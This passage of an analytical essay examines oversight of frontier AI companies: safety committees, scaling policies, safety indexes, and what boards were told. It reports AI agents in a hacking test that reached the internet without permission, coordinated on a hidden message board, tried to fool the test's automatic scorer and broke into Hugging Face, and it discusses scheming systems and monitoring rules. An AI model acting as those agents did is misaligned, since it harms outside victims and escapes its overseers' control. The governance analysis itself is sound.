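The SSC's remit extends beyond releases. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and it can require safety measures as well as halt a launch. The unpublished contract determines whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to start a training run or to give employees a new model. A committee of part-time directors couldn't approve every experiment at a company that runs so many, but it could set conditions in advance and check that staff follow them.

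OpenAI has built some of these controls at a lower level. Before employees can use a model, it must now pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend. Under the rules Forlini describes, automated monitors alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Unless the staff can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. This may be the strongest veto anywhere in OpenAI, because it takes effect without a meeting and uncertainty counts in favour of stopping.

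The rule has limits. The process still depends on people, as The Next Web (2026) noted. An hour is also a long time for software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, or a few hundred an hour. The rule also establishes who pauses a run but not who may restart it, and commercial pressure would be strongest on the decision to restart. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a tool called Control Room, listed on its *Safety* news page as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, divides the company's precautions into three stages: isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

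### A team and a board for internal use

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had proposed a fuller arrangement more than a year earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization" and argues that it deserves separate rules for three reasons. The system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, a few insiders get privileged access to it, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

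The paper focuses on two dangers. The first is a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If a company unknowingly used such a system to automate research, the system could gain computing power and influence over its successors before anyone noticed. The second is that a company whose AI improves very quickly in private could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Competition makes both worse, because the first company to automate its research pulls further ahead and may then prefer to keep its best model to itself.

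Their remedy includes two new bodies inside each company, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The two bodies would use technical monitoring and human review to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety framework. Before employees could use a new system, the company would have to test it for scheming. It would grant access in tiers, based on what each person needed. The company would also write a report on the system's abilities and safeguards at that point, and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

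Stix and colleagues draw partly on how other industries handle dangerous products before sale. Rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides often cover research and handling as well as sale. The researchers also examined more than 20 passed or proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because "deploy" need not mean public release.

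Splitting the work between a team and a board makes sense because full-time staff can watch a system every day, while a board can settle disputes that staff are too junior to win. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already resembles part of the team's job, and the SSC could perhaps serve as the board if it had staff and an explicit right to approve internal use.

Both bodies would still belong to the company, so managers could reorganise or close them. Internal use is also much easier to hide than a release. Customers, rivals and journalists notice a launch, and anyone can ask whether the oversight body approved it, but outsiders wouldn't know if 50 researchers had started using a model internally. The reports to government are therefore the most important part of the proposal, because without them a company could bypass both bodies and face no consequences.

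## Who writes the safety rules, and how outsiders grade compliance

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model that the company's own thresholds would let through. Most in-house reviewers have the narrower job of checking a model against the company's safety framework. Even if they are honest and well informed, they can't be stricter than the framework, which the company can rewrite.

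### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company sets a capability threshold, tests whether new models have reached it, and says which safeguards it will apply if they have.

OpenAI's Astra went through this process in 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Test results led OpenAI to slow work on Astra in August. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* announced this conclusion and covered the stronger safeguards that a model at this level needs.

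A company can loosen a framework by raising the threshold, making the test easier or accepting weaker safeguards. A reviewer who faithfully applies the new version may approve a model that would have been stopped under the old one.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. OpenAI's committee has a more direct role than the Trust because it approves the Preparedness Framework. Neither company gives a vote to anyone outside its own structure.

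### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026. Anthropic has changed thresholds, tests and safeguards over the years, and it keeps a public log of the changes.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed its safety rules for models that could copy themselves and operate on their own. The original rules automatically required stronger safeguards for such a model. The new ones required more tests and faster preparation instead, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify the stronger standard. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and stopped asking the board to approve the tests in advance, saying the best tests changed too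 often for that.

Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page that it broke some of the old rules, and lists four shortfalls from the first year. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. In both cases, the new version relaxed the requirement Anthropic had missed. Anthropic deserves some credit for the list, since outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. But a company that relaxes the rules it misses will usually look compliant the following year.

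In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this, and that many users bypassing the model's safeguards was the greater danger. Later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

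### The end of the unconditional pledge

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise applied regardless of what other companies did. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

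Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If it has or will soon have such a model and clearly no rival is close behind, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs.

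This doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell which situation it is in, and will have to use its judgement.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to hold back | Whenever its safeguards don't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low | When it has a clear lead, or when all its closest rivals have stronger precautions |
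| Role of rivals' conduct | None | Decides whether the promise applies |
| Future safeguards | Standards tied to each threshold | A strong argument for safety, recommended to the whole industry but not promised by Anthropic alone |
| Main publications | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do, so if one paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

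This is close to the sceptics' argument that competition makes restraint too costly for a single firm. Anthropic's version is about safety, not money, and it could be right. But it assumes that a pause wouldn't influence rivals, regulators or the public, and a public halt by a leading AI company might influence all three. It also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, which every company is inclined to believe about itself.

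The rewritten policy still contains some firm commitments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It must also explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to go ahead. It would be unusual for a company to publish such a report about its own product, but the report would be useful to a legislature.

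Version 3.0 also affected who decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must both approve the report only if the executives justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This is a rare case in which the trustees could refuse consent themselves. But the executives who write the report presumably also judge how much the comparison with rivals mattered to their decision.

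Later revisions expanded the trust's oversight role. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. Another April revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company has that freedom, and it gives an overseer nothing to enforce.

Critics have treated the rewrite as a test of Anthropic's character. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed it among reasons to doubt the company, alongside its huge computing deals and its spending on automated AI research. Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay of Mythos and strict filtering of biological questions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts the exchange and agrees that these were large sacrifices, but thinks other considerations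 forced several of them. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may often choose restraint and still not want a rule that requires it.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If Anthropic activated the threshold for automated AI research, any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model covered by that threshold would need at least one outside reviewer.

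### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic made a similar allowance for rivals, OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

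This clause is narrower than Anthropic's change and easier to oversee. OpenAI's ordinary rules stay in force until a rival does something that outsiders can see, and OpenAI must then publicly say that it is relaxing them. Journalists and the Safety and Security Committee would at least know when to start asking questions. Anthropic has already dropped its unconditional promise, so it doesn't have to announce an exception. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and a company under pressure could probably persuade itself that one more dangerous model adds little to the overall risk.

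OpenAI began a larger revision after its models attacked Hugging Face, saying on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra's approach to the critical threshold in cybersecurity.

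OpenAI found a danger that its framework hadn't handled well, added monitoring and alignment tests, and then began changing the written rules. It classified Astra under the existing framework while the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's November account of its precautions also covers how it responds to incidents and discloses them, but it doesn't appear to be the finished framework. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, it is hard to know whether the new controls will become commitments or remain practices that managers can drop without changing the written rules.

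### When a rule ought to change

Defenders of flexible rules have a good case. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative three years later, and a company that kept running uninformative tests just because its rules required them would waste its researchers' time. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them. Some revisions also made oversight stricter, such as the one that gave the trust a role in choosing reviewers.

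This defence works best when a company changes its rules because it has learned something about the danger or the tests. Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because of how rivals might behave, and it did not claim that the danger had shrunk. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required a written argument about the model's safety, not necessarily a pause, and Anthropic published a report of that sort anyway. The timing therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic was escaping a rule, but the old policy was starting to require difficult judgements when the company replaced it.

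A company could keep most of this flexibility and still reassure outsiders, for instance by applying a looser rule only to models it hasn't yet begun to train. Managers then couldn't relax a threshold because a finished model had failed it. This would be a nuisance when a rule was plainly wrong, but the company could let the overseers waive the delay.

Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks may not settle the matter either, because Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate compliance documents rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

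### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders learn little from a finding that a company followed its safety rules if the company can change those rules to suit its models. Several groups therefore compare companies against a common standard.

The best known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence on each company up to 3 June, and seven experts read it and graded the company in each area. The experts included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged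 their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
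| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Microsoft is not among the nine. Anthropic's B is the highest governance grade. Governance has only four indicators, so a reviewer's opinion of one or two facts could noticeably change a grade.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than their letter grades. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. They agreed with the complaint that outsiders can't tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. They also criticised all four leading companies for weakening or abandoning promises to pause, which they called "moving goalposts". They recommended that Anthropic reverse that change in version 3.0.

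Yet Anthropic's overall grade was still C+, as it had been the previous winter, before it dropped the pledge. Better work in other areas may have offset the change, but breaking its best-known safety promise didn't visibly lower Anthropic's grade in an index that the institute designed to create reputational pressure.

The institute also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before many employees have access to it. By late August, OpenAI required an alignment test at that stage. The index may have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the advice and before the requirement, is a much more likely cause.

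The reviewers relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns against treating the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs.

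The graders aren't entirely neutral. The institute campaigns on AI risk and published a statement in November condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Encode, Revanur's organisation, also campaigns for regulation. Such groups may mark the whole industry harshly, but the ranking doesn't seem to reflect a grudge, since Anthropic came first.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies more narrowly, on how well they identify, analyse and manage risk, and on who is responsible for doing so. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and it rated none of them better than weak. These scores predate both rewrites described above. Meta ranked ahead of Google DeepMind here but behind it in the institute's later ranking, which suggests that mid-table rankings depend a good deal on what the grader measures and when.

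### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more signed over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. The administration set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

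In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and anything that appeared after 2024. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

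The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. xAI was not a signatory. The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The other ten averaged 41%. Membership may encourage good practice, but the members are also large companies that train advanced models and have staff to document their practices.

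Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a stolen model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but its individual scores average 17%. Some of the companies that scored zero may have excellent security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves.

The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, overstates compliance. Many companies passed because they didn't make audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 84%.

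One indicator, based on the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, is closely related to in-house oversight. To score a point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Anthropic failed, as did OpenAI, despite its first place. Their safety teams may have had power in 2024, but outsiders had no good reason to think so from the companies' public documents.

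Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other conduct worked against that step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues found several commitments so vaguely worded that they questioned whether such promises mean much.

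### What the scores can show

These scores mostly measure disclosure. For example, the public learned of the two formal delays by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee only when its chair testified in court. Before then, a grader relying on public documents would have had to give it the same mark as a committee that had approved everything without reading it.

A company can also score well with an oversight body that does little. It can publish a charter, name the members and describe a procedure for raising concerns, which together cost far less than postponing a launch. Krawiec worries about this kind of cosmetic compliance, and grading companies on a checklist of documents makes the problem worse if customers or officials treat a high score as proof of good conduct. The institute's reviewers tried to look beyond the documents. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as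 written but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

Disclosure still has some value, because once a company has published a specific promise, employees and journalists can catch it breaking that promise. Anthropic's roadmap includes goals precise enough for this. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a January 2027 deadline for building an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded, after comparing the two for about five months. It made this assessment itself, but an outsider with access to the same results could check it.

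A bad grade doesn't require anyone to act, even if it is accurate. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the July index and didn't answer the survey, but it could still sell its models as before. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a similar point about outside testers in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), arguing that testing needs agreed standards of measurement, a way to tell the right outsiders about failures, and a duty to fix them.

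Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did to meet it and what they would have done anyway. An oversight body could add how many launches it delayed or changed and how often management overruled it. Readers could then tell whether a committee that says nothing publicly is working, provided someone outside the company could check the numbers.

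## What the overseers are told

An oversight body can act only on problems it hears about. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for instance, gets most of its information about a model from people lower in the company. An engineer who notices something odd will usually tell a team leader or whoever is on call. That person decides whether it matters and may pass it to a head of safety or security, who decides what the executives need to hear. The executives then brief the directors.

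News can get stuck at any of these steps for ordinary reasons, so directors can end up badly misinformed even if no one has lied to them. Someone with twenty alerts to clear may close one too quickly. A manager may call a failure minor because a fix is under way, and an executive may prefer to mention it after the launch.

### Operators, risk staff and auditors

Most listed companies try to manage this problem with the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Operators make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. Risk staff give the operators expert help and also monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors stay out of daily operations and tell the board whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. At an AI company, the operators would be the researchers who train a model and the teams that launch it. The risk staff would include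 the people who test it for dangerous abilities.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should have internal auditors, which they seemed to lack at the time. He worries that executives may tell directors only what they want to hear. A head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on the size of the risks.

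Auditors could ask why a company's safety tests cover some abilities and not others, or whether the results predict what a model does in ordinary use. They could attend the meetings where researchers discuss a worrying result and object if the researchers explain it away. Schuett also wants them to check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, since the cost of a pause gives people a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

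Schuett acknowledges that auditors annoy busy people and slow them down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in it that delayed the model by further weeks or months. He thinks society would have gained from that delay, and perhaps OpenAI too. He adds that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. The quality of an audit also depends on the auditors, and few people know both AI and auditing. For these reasons he wants outside assessors as well, and eventually regulation.

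Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This is encouraging, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. An auditor investigating fraud also knows roughly what to look for, which isn't always true of someone testing an AI model for hidden abilities.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions, such as how much technical information auditors need and whether they should be employees or outsiders. The question of access may be the hardest to settle. Auditors who can't see how a model works have to trust much of what the researchers tell them, but everyone who can see it could leak it. The companies that signed the White House Accord will have to decide this soon, as they set up the internal teams they promised.

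### What OpenAI's board did not hear

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a May 2024 interview on the podcast The TED AI Show that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

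Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the outside review, which found that the dismissal was not about product safety. He and Larry Summers, another new director, added in The Economist that ChatGPT had begun as a research project using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in their dealings with him.

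This reply explains why nobody may have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the board wasn't told. The model was old, and few people expected a free chat window to make it famous. That is a good reason for directors not to rely on management to judge which launches are important. A standing rule that management tell the board about every public launch beforehand would have taken OpenAI almost no effort to follow.

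Another failure involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft created to review major releases. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about the test in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had used the model and that the board had not reviewed the test in advance.

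OpenAI's independent directors found out by chance, according to an extract from Keach Hagey's book about Altman that The Wall Street Journal published in 2025. An employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

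The test in India was small, and the joint board approved it later. Still, a review board that relies on companies to submit their releases won't notice when they leave one out. Toner caught the other problem by asking to see a document. Directors could do this routinely or have an auditor do it.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, information stopped much further down the company. Staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks with OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work alone on a task for a long time. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

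| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | — |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents in a hacking test | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline and made fixes; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
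| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | — |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a worried customer |
| 19 July | Another OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert | Began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | Told Hugging Face and began containment; told the public the next day |

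OpenAI therefore took a week from the end of the attack, and more than three weeks from the June alert, to work out that it was the attacker. Its own monitoring tool prompted the final investigation, but it seems to have made the connection through contact with the victim, Hugging Face. According to Willison's (2026) notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

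On-call staff traced the June alert to agents using a message board. OpenAI admits that more than a week later, in early July, neither the message board's existence nor the importance of the agents' messages was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The staff who knew had not made this clear to their own bosses, who rank well below the directors. The SSC has the right to halt a model, but that right is of little use if such news doesn't reach it. It is unclear who eventually told the SSC or the full board of directors, or when.

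The on-call staff had an excuse, since an agent hacking during a hacking test looks like it is doing what it was asked. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this concession. A rule that any unauthorised contact between a test and the internet must be reported to a senior person might have helped more than better judgement, because the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether it was serious.

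OpenAI has since introduced a rule of this kind, which requires staff to pause a run if they can't quickly dismiss an alarm. Previously, it closely watched only its "highest risk workloads", as Forlini reported. The new system may not be working as intended. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI's monitors took only minutes to catch another agent escaping on 20 September, but that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Under the new rule, staff should have paused it within about an hour.

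OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate the July attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published 91 pages on it in August. They found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had taken part, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and called this "an excellent precedent".

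OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the sighting in May, the June alert, the discovery on 5 July and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice what it had done. METR and Redwood could explain how the agents behaved, but they were in a poor position to judge the managers. OpenAI itself provided the main public account of who knew what at the company.

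Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had made 27 of the incidents public by then, according to IBTimes UK. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that the lawsuit singles it out for something every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

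It would be useful to know how many of the 80 incidents the SSC heard about, and how soon. The lawsuit could make this harder to find out, because Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's parent, as well as the company. As a defendant, the Foundation now has its own reasons to be careful about what it writes down.

### A review that Anthropic published

Anthropic has tried something closer to an audit. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for holes in the company's safety arguments, reviewed the report, and Anthropic published both reviews. Schuett mentions this team as a possible model for auditors who want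 to test whether an AI system can deceive its developers.

Both sets of reviewers accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk, but they doubted some of its arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. Readers could therefore see that Anthropic's own employees did not find every part of the reasoning convincing. A board would want to know this, and executives might be tempted to leave it out of a summary.

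The exercise was fairly safe for Anthropic, however. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the reviewers could no longer delay its launch, and they agreed with the conclusion. A harder test would be for the team to tell Anthropic that an unreleased model was too dangerous. The reviewers are also colleagues of the people they review, whereas internal auditors would answer to the board.

### The dismissals of October 2026

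The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 dispute its reasons. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Mikita Balesni say managers linked their dismissals to their dealings with outside safety groups. Korbak says he heard this only orally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

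Jasmine Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason for her dismissal, that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to that email for work and had asked nearly a year earlier for the access to be removed. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired all broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described and denied that they were fired for raising safety concerns. The leaders declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem was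 wider than their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information described a new technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

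Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking confidential information to the press. Balesni says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' written reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

People inside OpenAI already disagreed about METR's access. Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Both concerns were reasonable. Model designs are worth a great deal to rivals, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak them. But an evaluator who learns only what managers have approved will tend to miss what they would rather hide.

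Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but the damage to oversight may not depend on it, because OpenAI's remaining employees have to guess too. The three fired researchers are not neutral witnesses, but their warning about frightened colleagues is plausible. OpenAI's assurances that it welcomes open discussion don't settle much, because, as thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out, the company would say so whether or not it meant it.

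The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. This would protect staff, who would know what was allowed, and the company, which could show when someone had broken the rules. The researchers' letter also gives the SSC an obvious reason to examine the evidence behind the dismissals. It could do this in private, without revealing any secrets, and tell staff whether the evidence supported OpenAI's account.

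Their warnings reached the top of the company. Balesni says he discussed the proposal on readable reasoning with a board member and a senior executive. A director who hears a concern this way still needs to find out later what happened to the person who raised it.

### Protection for people who speak up

OpenAI has faced similar complaints before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, says he lost his job for taking security concerns to the board, which OpenAI denies. That June, current and former employees published an open letter about the lack of protection for whistleblowers. They wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

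California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has given some of these employees legal protection since it took effect in January 2026. If an employee works on serious safety risks, the developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. In principle, a board can now learn of a danger even if no executive wants to tell it.

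The law has gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1bn of damage, so a worry that models are becoming harder to monitor may not count. Its list of protected reports doesn't include those made to an outside evaluator such as METR. Quarterly reporting is also slow. Less than seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face.

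Schuett suggests internal auditors could take reports from whistleblowers. An employee worried about a secret model design could then show the auditors everything without breaking confidentiality, and the auditors could take the matter to the directors. This would work only if employees believed the auditors were independent of management, and many would probably wait to see what happened to the first person who made a report.

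### Boeing's engineers

The aircraft maker Boeing shows how pressure can affect inspectors who work for the company they inspect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of new aircraft on its behalf because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

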